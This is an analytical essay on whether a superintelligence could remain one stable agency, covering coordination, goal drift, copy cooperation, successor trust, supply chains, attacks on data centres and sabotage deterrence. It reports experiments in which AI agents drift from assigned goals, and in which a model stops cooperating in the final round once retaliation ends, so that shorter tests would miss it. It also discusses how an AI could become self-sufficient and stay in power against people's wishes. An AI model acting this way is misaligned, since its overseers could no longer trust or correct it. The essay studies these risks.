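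Long, deliberate exploration is more difficult. An entrepreneur or scientist may spend ten years on an idea that nearly everyone thinks is wrong. To do the same, a central system would have to give some of its parts resources and leave them alone for a long time, even though it expected them to fail. The parts would develop different knowledge and perhaps different priorities, and the system would later have to bring them back together. It would lose the new ideas if it did this too soon, and it might no longer be one system if it waited too long.

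The system also has to judge what its explorers find. If the judge has the same blind spots as the explorers, it will reject the discoveries that matter most. The system could use several judges with different standards and reserve part of its budget for projects that all of them dislike. But the centre would still choose the judges and the size of the reserve, so a mistake by the centre could affect everything below it.

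A central system could search more efficiently than independent inventors, who often duplicate each other's work or repeat experiments that failed elsewhere without publicity. It could record every failure and direct each agent to try something new. But because of that record, it might also be less likely to retry an idea that failed only because some necessary part didn't exist yet.

One system could probably produce enough variety internally. The known obstacles are conflicts of interest, poor communication and limited resources, and these would hinder a system of aligned copies less than they hinder a human organisation. This conclusion is tentative because nobody has shown that a system can protect itself against errors in its own standards of judgement.

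One way to reduce shared blind spots is to use models with different training. The system would no longer be a single model, but it could still act as a single agent. So far there is little evidence that mixing models improves results. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. The centralised ones scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model, and the decentralised ones scored only 2 points higher. But these teams were answering questions with known answers, and variety should matter more when nobody knows what to look for.

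### Anand's bound on coordination

Anand (2025), in *Coordination Requires Simplification*, argues that the cost of agreement itself limits large groups. The paper derives a minimum length, in bits, for a coordination protocol, which includes both the rules and the information that agents need in order to agree:

*L* ≥ *NK* log₂ *K* × (1 − ρ) + [*N*(*N* − 1)/2] × [*d*(*d* + 3)/2] × log₂(1/ε)

*N* is the number of agents and *K* is the size in bits of each agent's model of the world. ρ is the average overlap between those models, *d* the number of objectives that may conflict, and ε the error the agents can tolerate. The first term covers what the agents must tell each other about their models. In the second, each pair of agents compares objectives, which takes *d* numbers for the objectives themselves and *d*(*d* + 1)/2 for how they vary together, for a total of *d*(*d* + 3)/2.

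For 100 agents with 100-bit models that overlap by 90%, two objectives and a tolerance of 1%, the first term is about 6,600 bits and the second about 164,000. (Anand gives 76,000 for the second, which doesn't match the formula.) The total is about 21 kilobytes, far more than people can hold in working memory, which Anand puts at around 100 bits, but a computer can handle it easily. Even a million such agents would need only about 2 terabytes, which a link of 100 gigabits per second can carry in under three minutes. The bound becomes a serious obstacle only when there are many conflicting objectives. With a thousand of them, a million agents would need more than six months on the same link.

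Organising the agents in groups also reduces the second term. Anand calculates that it then grows with *N*^(4/3) instead of *N*². If a million agents form 10,000 groups of 100, it falls from 2 terabytes to about 0.4 gigabytes. But the groups then deal with each other through summaries, which leave out detail.

The bound applies only weakly to copies with a common aim. Anand states it for agents that differ from one another, and the proof assumes that they can't know how similar they are until they have communicated. Copies can know this from the start. Their developer can give them all the same objectives in one set of instructions, so the cost grows with the number of copies rather than the number of pairs. The factor 1 − ρ is also close to zero until their memories diverge. This holds only while each copy can rely on the others being what they appear to be.

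Anand's second result is that groups tend to choose plans that everyone can easily find and accept, even when better ones exist, because it's hard to get the consent of many agents. If each agent independently has a 99% chance of accepting a plan, a hundred agents will all accept it 37% of the time, and a thousand almost never will. Many committees do behave this way, but copies with the same information tend to accept or reject a plan together, and a planner with authority over them doesn't need their consent. For copies, then, Anand's argument supports central direction.

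### The argument that lasting intelligence must be plural

In a paper on the research archive Zenodo, Sahoo makes the broader claim that no single system with limited resources can act intelligently for an indefinite time if some of its mistakes are irreversible. Sahoo presents this as an impossibility result derived from five sources.

Small risks accumulate over time, so a system with a 1% chance of fatal failure each year has only a 37% chance of lasting a century. If there are ten such systems and they fail independently, the chance that at least one lasts is about 99%. Copies of one model would not fail independently, because they share their flaws. Systems with separate aims may also fight each other, a risk that a lone system doesn't face.

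Another source is the theory of *online learning*, which studies how well a system can do when making a long series of predictions against an opponent. An opponent who can foresee every choice of a fixed predictor can make it wrong every time. A system that takes advice from several experts, and gives more influence to those that have done well, is much safer. With ten experts and 10,000 yes-or-no predictions, the standard method makes on average at most about 107 more mistakes than the best expert. But this method is for a single decision-maker, so it is an argument for several opinions within a system, not for several systems.

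Sahoo also cites the limits of communication and consensus, but these only slow a large system down. The theory of repeated interaction, which Sahoo cites too, assumes more than one player, so it can't show that there must be more than one. Sahoo's last point is the danger of keeping fixed objectives for a very long time. This does apply to copies, because they would all share any mistake in their common aim.

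Sahoo's conclusion is weaker than the paper's phrase "singular superintelligence" suggests. The plurality Sahoo calls for consists of redundancy, multiple evaluators, arbitration, modules with some autonomy, and governance constraints, all of which one organisation can have. Even if the derivations are correct, they rule out only a system with no internal divisions, not a singleton in Bostrom's sense, which can contain many agents with their own goals.

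Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, likewise argue that intelligence is social and plural. They point to findings that advanced models reason more accurately by internally simulating exchanges among several agents. These findings also show that a single set of weights can contain some plurality. They expect future progress to depend on societies of people and AIs with institutions to govern them. This is a prediction about what will work best, and it doesn't show that a single agency is impossible.

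Central control is hardest to combine with differing internal views when the centre is wrong. If the centre can overrule its evaluators, they offer little protection against its mistakes. If it can't, the evaluators share the final say, much as a constitutional court does in a state. Such a system can still act as a single agent, provided that all its parts accept the procedure for settling disputes.

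## Whether the parts keep the same goals

Parts that accept a procedure for settling disputes today may reject it later if their goals change. A superintelligence that lasts would replace its hardware, retrain its weights and reorganise its parts many times, and each change could leave some parts with different goals from the rest.

The writer Wolf Tivy argues in Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* that this would destroy any singleton. Tivy says a successful value system changes the world until the concepts people use to express their values no longer fit it. Liberty, for example, was a clear idea in eighteenth-century America, but Tivy thinks its own success has made it ambiguous and sometimes harmful. A singleton that transformed the world would meet this problem much sooner.

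A large system also needs specialised parts, and Tivy argues that these develop interests of their own. Intelligence agencies, military branches and powerful cities have their own politics even when they agree on ultimate values. Rival plans also create competing interests. A superintelligence might be unsure whether to rely on something like present-day industry or on self-replicating nanotechnology. It would have to build both to compare them, and the two would then compete for space and resources.

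An outside enemy can force factions to cooperate, but a singleton has none. Tivy therefore expects the singleton's parts to seek independence from each other and sometimes go to war, which destroys any values that don't help them win.

Lastly, Tivy doubts that anyone can design an AI that avoids this problem. A designer would want proof that the AI will keep its goals and cooperate with its own copies, so that copies in different data centres never end up in armed conflict. Tivy thinks that theorems such as Gödel's and Löb's suggest no such proof is possible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, looked for one for about twenty years and, according to Tivy, has given up.

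### Outdated values

Outdated concepts are a serious problem for a system with fixed values, but a system can change its values and still be one agency. Bostrom's definition of a singleton requires a single highest decision-maker, which may want different things at different times. Unity is in danger mainly when some parts adopt a change and others don't. The United States has amended its constitution 27 times and is still one state, because its parts accepted the changes together. When southern states refused to accept the result of the 1860 election, the country split and fought a civil war.

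Goals also differ in how much interpretation they need. "Protect liberty" needs much more than "keep these weights in command of every army". A singleton with crude goals might therefore be more stable than one with good goals.

Tivy claims more broadly that every value system is a simplified model of reality and must give way when reality turns out to be more complex. This treats values too much like predictions. Evidence can show that a plan for protecting forests is failing, but that is no reason to stop wanting forests.

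### Parts with their own interests

Copies of an AI lack the rivalry over pay and status that divides human departments, but a planner could accidentally create rivalry among them. If the planner gave more chips to the groups that reported the best results, groups that exaggerated would grow, even if no copy meant to deceive. If an owner retrained some copies only to raise a factory's output, those copies might come to care more about output than about the common goal.

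Copies with identical weights can still conflict if each copy's goal refers to that copy. If each of a million copies has the goal of keeping itself running, they have a million different goals, which will conflict when there isn't enough electricity for all of them. To avoid this, the copies need a goal that doesn't refer to any particular copy, such as keeping the whole system running.

Two copies with the same impersonal goal gain nothing from independence itself, but they could still fight out of suspicion. After a week without contact, the copy in us-west can't be sure that nobody has altered the copy in us-east, and might disable it as a precaution. The copy in us-east has the same reason to strike first. A reliable way to inspect each other would do more to prevent this than having a common enemy would.

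The historical evidence on outside enemies is mixed. The Roman historian Sallust blamed Rome's internal conflicts on the destruction of its rival Carthage in 146 BC, which fits Tivy's argument. But Japan's army and navy competed for materials and hid information from each other during the Second World War, even though they faced extremely dangerous enemies.

An animal's body may be a better comparison for copied software than a state. A human body has tens of trillions of cells with nearly identical genes. The cells specialise, yet they cooperate for decades whether or not anything threatens the body. The main exception is cancer, which starts when cells with mutations multiply at the expense of others. Tivy allows that values can be fairly stable when they come directly from a system's need to survive and reproduce, which may be true of cells. Even so, cells show that specialised parts needn't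 become rivals, and computers copy data far more accurately than cells copy genes.

Tivy also points out that people change even their fundamental values. But a brain changes whenever it learns and nobody can restore it to an earlier state, whereas a model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use and its owner can keep a backup. The comparison would be closer for a model that learned continuously.

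### What Gödel and Löb rule out

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem is more general and shows that such a system can prove "if *p* is provable, then *p* is true" only if it can already prove *p*. The system therefore can't prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if it is provable. Tivy also cites the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop. No program can do this for every possible program.

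These results rule out methods that would work in every case, but people can still prove facts about particular programs. In 2009, for instance, Australian researchers completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, follows its specification.

Löb's theorem can even help programs cooperate. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each player does better by defecting, so the usual prediction is that both will defect.

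The outcome can change if the players are programs that read each other's code first. A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but this is fragile. Adding a comment to one program's code, which doesn't change what it does, would make two such programs defect against each other (Critch 2016, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*).

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a more flexible program called FairBot. It cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When FairBot plays against itself, each program seems bound to wait for the other, but in fact they cooperate:

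1. Let *p* be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
2. FairBot's code makes it cooperate if it finds a proof of *p*. So if *p* is provable, *p* is true.
3. Anyone who reads the code can prove step 2, and so can FairBot's own formal system.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove *p*. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

The argument also works for two FairBots written in different programming languages. FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects, as long as FairBot's formal system proves only true statements. A stricter program, PrudentBot, also requires proof, before cooperating, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but not with programs that cooperate with everyone.

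FairBot has unlimited time to search for proofs. Critch proved that programs can also cooperate when they consider only proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough. Löb's theorem is therefore a poor reason to think that copies of an AI can't cooperate.

The practical obstacles are more serious. FairBot is a few lines long, but nobody can prove much about what a model with billions of weights will do. Two copies with the same weights are no longer the same program once their memories differ. Each copy must also make sure the code it reads is the code the other machine is running. Even readable code doesn't guarantee cooperation. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models wrote programs for games of this kind, and some of the strategies were cooperative while others were deceptive.

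### Trusting a successor

A superintelligence that improves itself has to decide when to hand over to a new version. LessWrong's *tiling agents* describes agents that create similar or better versions of themselves, which then do the same, like tiles repeating across a floor. The problem is how the first agent can know that later ones will keep its goals.

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and its successor will follow the same rule with the same axioms. To approve the successor, the agent must show that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. But this requires the agent to trust its own formal system in general, which Löb's theorem rules out. The agent could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the last. This problem, known as the *Löbian obstacle*, supports Tivy's argument better than the prisoner's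 dilemma does.

However, an agent may not need proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say in *Understanding Trust* that one agent trusts another if it would not modify the other when given the chance. They build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. The agents in their theorems follow *updateless decision theory*, which means they take the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in.

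In the simplest theorem, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once, and its success depends only on its outward behaviour. It then has no reason to modify itself, because it could choose the same behaviour without the modification. But a real agent can't work out every response in advance, and it can't fully predict a successor more intelligent than itself.

Another of their theorems allows for this uncertainty, but only under strong assumptions. Each modification can change only one response, and the agent must know how good its future choice will be before it knows what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They describe the theorems as mathematical sketches. The problem remains unsolved for agents with limited computing power.

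Even an agent that wants to keep its goals could lose them by accident when it trains a successor. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. In games such as the prisoner's dilemma, the share of cooperative choices fell from 50.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. In Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. The developers may not have tried to preserve this trait, so the results show only that a trait can change a lot when nobody protects it.

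Tests of a successor can also miss how it behaves once others can no longer punish it. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds but never in the last, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. A nine-round test would have missed this. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round. Affonso ran only one trial of each combination of game and opponent for these newer models, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A successor that cooperates only while others can punish it is especially dangerous to a singleton, because handing over control removes the threat of punishment.

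Small risks also add up over many replacements. For a 90% chance that none of 1,000 replacements goes wrong, each one's chance of going wrong must be below about 1 in 9,500.

### The case for very long stability

*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is the strongest reply to Tivy. They argue that an AI-run institution could pursue the same values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. It would need the support of most of the world's economic and military powers at the start, and would have to be strong enough to defend itself afterwards.

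They first argue that an AI institution could preserve its founders' intentions in far more detail than a state does. The founders of a state leave a short text, and later generations disagree about what it means. An AI institution could store complete AI systems or simulated human minds that understand what the founders intended. Digital copies are exact, and error correction can repair damage before it accumulates.

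AI systems could then put the stored values into practice. They don't age or die, so the institution wouldn't have to hand power to a new generation with different ideas. It could fill every post with copies of a system it had already tested, and restart any copy that might have drifted from the stored original. When it faced an unfamiliar question, it could consult the stored originals.

A rough calculation supports the claim about storage. A model with 405 billion two-byte weights takes up about 6.5 trillion bits. Suppose each bit in an archive has a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping each year, and archives fail independently. The system regularly compares its archives and resets each bit to the majority value. An error then becomes permanent only if the same bit flips in most of the archives between two comparisons.

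| Archives | Comparison | Average time until one bit is permanently wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | once a year | 51,000 years |
| 3 | once a day | 19 million years |
| 5 | once a year | 15 trillion years |

Real archives can share causes of failure, so these figures are optimistic, but random decay clearly wouldn't limit how long a stored goal lasts. Two sites can also easily check that their weights match. A computer can reduce a file of any size to a 32-byte fingerprint that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file, so the sites only need to exchange and compare fingerprints.

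Restarts also counter one of Tivy's best points, that the parts of a system will adapt until they can evade even a superintelligent ruler. The parts adapt this way by accumulating successful tricks, and a restart erases those tricks.

The main difficulty is that a restart also erases useful learning. A system that never kept what its parts learned would soon fail to understand the world it was changing, so it has to store some of that learning in new weights or in notes. The originals lack this learning too. Someone has to explain the changed world to them before they can judge a question about it, and whoever chooses the explanation can influence the answer. The institution could brief several originals separately and compare their answers, but it would still have to choose between the answers if they disagreed.

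A system may lack a single consistent set of goals even before it is copied. In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) considers AI systems whose choices fit different preferences in different contexts, so that no single preference ranking explains all their choices. Even perfect copies of such a system would pursue different goals in different circumstances.

The argument also requires developers to give an AI the intended goals. If they fail, error correction will preserve the wrong goals. That would be bad for the founders but might not divide the system, because copies with the same wrong goals can still act together.

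### Experiments on goal drift

Current AI agents can drift from their goals even when their weights don't change. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. The agents then received emails and news articles that pushed them towards the opposite goal but never directly ordered them to change. The researchers scored drift by how much less of its budget an agent invested as instructed than it did without this pressure, from 0 for no drift to 1 for the most possible.

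When the instructions stated only the goal of maximising profit, four models had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93. They drifted much less when the instructions also told them to ignore emissions. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, but every model drifted to some degree. Arike and colleagues found evidence that agents increasingly imitated patterns in their own records as the records grew longer.

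Newer models withstand the same pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 simulated quarters in any model they tested except the older GPT-4o mini. They then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had them manage the fund for another ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the correct goal but struggled to return to it fully. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 were the only models that recovered consistently in this experiment, and only GPT-5.1 did so across all the fund experiments.

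The drift came from the records, so a check of these models' weights would have found nothing wrong. This is a weakness in any plan that relies on restarting copies from a stored original, because a fresh copy that reads its predecessor's notes may pick up the drift along with the useful information.

New orders from the centre may not solve the problem either. In another test, Menon and colleagues waited 15 quarters, then changed the instruction from maximising profit to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models and the reasoning version of Sonnet switched. The researchers ran each fund experiment only ten times, and records had different effects in a simulated emergency room. The results therefore show that agents can inherit drift, but not how often they would in real work.

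Drift doesn't necessarily keep growing. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that in long conversations it levelled off, and that reminders of the goal reduced it. In a simple model of this levelling off, each turn adds an amount *e* of drift and removes a share *r* of the existing drift, so drift settles at *e*/*r*. If *e* is 0.02 and *r* is 0.1, it settles at 0.2. Reminders that raised *r* to 0.4 would reduce it to 0.05.

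### Whether copies cooperate with each other

Copies of the same model don't automatically treat each other as allies. In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), four copies of a model played a game in which each received 10 points a round and chose how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among them. The group scored highest if every copy contributed all its points, but each copy could raise its own score by contributing less.

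The researchers told some groups that they were playing against themselves and told others only that they were playing against AI agents. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 instructed to put the common good first contributed up to 2.5 points more per round when told they were playing against themselves. Copies of Llama 4 instructed to maximise their own payoff contributed less and stopped cooperating sooner when told this, while copies of Qwen3 with the same instructions contributed more. Only 7 of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant, and the game is far simpler than real work, but identical weights were clearly not enough to produce full cooperation.

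Cooperating copies also need a way to recover from mistakes. In Affonso's games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 4.5% of the time after its opponent defected, and Gemini 3 Flash only 0.3%. If a lost message led two copies of the same model to defect against each other, then at these rates it would take about 11 rounds on average before one of the Claude copies cooperated again, and about 170 rounds for the Gemini copies. A planner with authority over both copies could end the dispute at once by telling them to start again.

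### Correcting drift faster than it spreads

A single agency could last even if its parts sometimes drifted, but it would have to correct them faster than the drift spread. Suppose that *n* copies a day read a drifted copy's notes, that each has a chance *q* of adopting the drift, and that the system takes *t* days to find the drifted copy, restart it and remove its notes. On average, it passes the drift to

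*R* = *n* × *q* × *t*

other copies. Epidemiologists use the same kind of formula for infections. With five readers a day, a 10% chance of adoption and one day to correct the problem, *R* is 0.5. Each drifted copy then leads to an average of two drifted copies in total, including itself, before the drift dies out. If correction takes three days, *R* is 1.5, and the drift can spread through the whole system.

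Nobody has measured these quantities in a large system, but the system's owner could influence all of them. Using models as resistant as GPT-5.1 would lower *q*, and more frequent inspections would shorten *t*. Letting fewer copies read each other's notes would lower *n*, though the copies would learn less from one another.

The system must also be able to restart a copy that tries to prevent it, so no part can have enough control over its own power, chips and communications to resist the rest. The inspectors should work from the original instructions rather than the notes of the copies they inspect, or they may inherit the same drift.

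The centre is the hardest part to correct, because its orders reach every copy. Parts with the power to overrule it can protect the original goals, but they can also split the system by using that power when the centre is right. To stay a single agent with lasting goals, the system therefore needs a rule for replacing the centre that all the parts will follow, even when they disagree about whether it has drifted from those goals.

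## Attack, supply and upkeep

Even if all its parts keep the same goals, a superintelligence still needs replacement chips, electricity, water and people to make repairs. An enemy could cut these off or attack its sites directly.

### Replacing the chips

Accelerators are the largest regular expense. One gigawatt of NVIDIA's 120-kilowatt NVL72 racks is about 8,300 racks, or 600,000 accelerators. At an assumed $3 million per rack, they would cost $25 billion. This works out to about $42,000 per accelerator, close to the price in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design.

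yearly cost = number of racks × price per rack / working life in years

| Working life | Accelerators replaced per day | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 550 | $8.3 billion |
| 5 years | 330 | $5.0 billion |
| 10 years | 160 | $2.5 billion |

Replacing the equipment every five years costs more than nine times as much as the site's electricity. The equipment's price is uncertain because large buyers negotiate in private, and the yearly replacement cost changes in proportion to that price.

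Cloud companies typically write off servers after five or six years, but many chips would work for longer. Meta's Llama 3 training run had one unexpected stop for every 5.8 years of chip time, and many of those stops didn't destroy a chip. The main reason to replace working chips is competition. At the current pace of improvement, chips five years newer do about six times as much computing with the same electricity.

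A superintelligence without rivals could keep its old chips, run them cool and replace only those that broke. Upkeep is therefore most expensive while the system is still competing for dominance.

A blockade on new chips would work slowly. If chips last ten years on average and fail at random, half would still work after seven years and a tenth after 23. The greater danger is falling behind a rival that can still buy chips, because the record for computing capacity at one site more than triples each year.

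### Few suppliers

The supply of advanced AI chips depends on very few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print their finest patterns. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the fast memory that AI accelerators use. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) says that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

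Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity, according to figures from the market researcher IDC that Android Authority reported in December 2026. If AI's demand for memory doubled before manufacturers could build more factories, it would use up the rest, leaving none for phones and ordinary computers.

AI companies try to secure their supplies with long contracts. In November 2026 Fortune reported that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the $17 billion the company earned in the third quarter. The contracts are useful only if the suppliers can deliver and Anthropic keeps growing fast enough to pay them.

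A country without the best foreign chips can still build large AI sites, but it may get much less computing from them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own Ascend chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Some of that difference may be due to the site's size rather than the quality of its chips.

The buildings also need scarce parts. FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) points to copper, the special steel in transformers, and photonic components, which carry data as light. It warns that a shortage of any of these would slow the US military as well as industry, because both rely on the same commercial power and server networks. Buyers often wait two years or more for a large transformer, so a site that loses several and has no spares could be short of power for a long time.

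Fuel and water have to arrive continuously. If a gigawatt site lost its grid connection and ran on diesel generators at 40% efficiency, it would burn about 6 million litres a day, or 200 large tanker lorries' worth. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* says some larger data centres use up to 5 million gallons (about 19 million litres) of water a day. Newer cooling systems that circulate liquid through the racks need less.

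A chip shortage would weaken the system over years, but a loss of fuel or cooling water could stop a site within hours or days. Storing a few weeks' worth of fuel and water is relatively cheap, whereas a stockpile of chips costs far more and becomes outdated.

### Running the supply chain without people

People currently do much of the work of supply and upkeep, so they could weaken a superintelligence by refusing to continue. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes a milestone at which people would lose that power, when a population of AIs could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. The AIs would have to run mines, chip factories and power stations, and make the robots that work in them.

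In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI will no longer need humans. Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks it is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee, a technology journalist, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it will never happen.

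Part of the disagreement is about robots. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are of little use today mainly because the AI controlling them isn't good enough, and AI is improving fast. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are a serious problem too. Robots lack the fine sense of touch of human hands, and a prototype may need repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades.

Lee also expects a long delay between a working prototype and widespread use. Six years before the debate, he reported on Starship's delivery robots, which seemed to work well and looked ready to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still far from being everywhere. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots.

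Even very fast growth in production would not make up for robots that wear out within a week. Cotra suggests that factories make around 10,000 humanoid robots a year. If output doubled every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years and would pass 100 million in the fourteenth. But if each robot lasted only a week, only about 100,000 of the 10 million would be working at any time in the tenth year.

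Knowledge may be as hard to replace as labour. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know details such as which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this work, and that a more capable AI could learn the rest by experiment.

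AI Impacts makes a related argument about an AI that might want to kill everyone. To be confident of surviving, the AI would first have to show that it could run its whole supply chain. Otherwise its survival would depend on untested skills. This is a good reason to expect a cautious AI to wait, but a weaker one if the AI can keep using existing chips, which would give it years to learn how to make new ones. It would still have to keep the power stations and cooling systems running from the first day.

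Cotra also considers a superintelligence that avoids most of these problems by designing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks the machines might take decades to develop. Nobody has built anything close to one, so there is little evidence on how long it would take.

A system could need far fewer people long before it needed none. Cotra imagines unskilled workers who wear head-mounted cameras and take instructions from an AI through earpieces. She thinks thousands of people might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee expects the number to be at least in the millions, because small tasks that robots can't do are spread all over the world. A mine in Chile that needs a person for 1% of its work still needs someone on site.

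A superintelligence doesn't need to be self-sufficient to dominate the world. Governments depend on millions of people too, and they stay in power by paying, persuading or threatening them. The workers a superintelligence relied on could stop it only if enough of them refused at the same time and it couldn't replace them. Self-sufficiency would remove this possibility, so it matters most for how long a superintelligence could stay in power against people's wishes.

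### Attacks on data centres in 2026

In 2026 several data centres suffered serious damage in wars. In early March, Iranian drones hit two facilities in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon's cloud company, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and another drone struck near a third in Bahrain, damaging it. AWS reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting. A month later, according to the Modern War Institute, an attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai.

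AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres far enough apart to fail separately in most accidents. In Bahrain, damage from the Iranian strikes spread to several zones, and the whole region went offline in April. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in September AWS gave up trying to recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. The company said the damage in Bahrain was more than its backup arrangements could withstand.

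Most customers recovered by moving to other regions. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes AWS as saying that these customers restored backups or copied data that was still accessible. Backups within a region protect against ordinary faults, but an enemy who can reach one zone can probably reach the others. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on infrastructure, so a shortage of money doesn't explain why the sites were still out of service after six months.

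In October, Ukrainian drones disabled three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* notes that the sites housed Yandex's three supercomputers, whose NVIDIA A100 chips Russia will find hard to replace. Ukraine was retaliating for Russian attacks on its own data centres. On 19 October a Russian missile destroyed one owned by the Ukrainian telecoms company Datagroup, which told The New Voice of Ukraine (*Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center*, 2026) that it could not restore the site.

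Large data centres are easy targets because they can't move and are hard to hide. Epoch AI's satellite tracking covers 86 AI sites with about 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. A military intelligence service would presumably find more.

The UAE is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Burying the racks would protect them from many weapons, but their heat would still have to reach coolers at the surface. If the cooling water warmed by 10 °C, a gigawatt site would need to pump about 24,000 litres a second to those coolers. An enemy could stop the computers by damaging the coolers, though these would be easier to replace than the chips.

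The data centres hit in 2026 were in or near war zones, and most of them ran ordinary cloud services. Modern War Institute points out that the United States and China can place most of their data centres within their own borders, where only a very aggressive attacker would strike them. The 2026 attacks are good evidence that states at war will target data centres, but weaker evidence that anyone could destroy a well-defended site in the middle of a large country.

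An attack that destroys a data centre removes computing capacity, but the model survives if its owner has a recent copy of the weights elsewhere. The largest sites have taken less than two years to build, so an owner without spare capacity could need that long to replace the loss, or longer during a war or a chip shortage.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that this vulnerability could prevent any state from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They expect a state with sole control of a superintelligence could develop weapons that made its rivals helpless, perhaps even against nuclear attack. The rivals couldn't safely trust a promise not to use the superintelligence against them, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every state expected such sabotage, none would attempt the project.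 They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Sabotage could range from covert interference with a training run to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes. In their defence of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja say the activity most worth deterring is fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors with little human oversight. They want states to explain in advance what would lead them to act, accept inspections, and avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that rivals see it as a threat. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on stopping a project before it becomes dangerous.

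*Superintelligence Strategy* assumes that states can see each other's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that they often can't. Satellites can count data centres but can't detect better algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because it had needed much less money and hardware than comparable American models. A state could miss a breakthrough, or attack a harmless project by mistake. A state that monitored 20 projects, with a 5% chance each year of mistaking any given one for an imminent threat, would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm a year.

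Progress could also be too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja report David Abecassis's objection that autonomous AI research might produce a superintelligence within days or weeks. They reply that most projections give months to years, and that states could agree on earlier warning signs. Both the objection and the reply depend on forecasts of something that has never happened. The reply is also stronger for projects that need visible new data centres than for a sudden improvement on existing chips.

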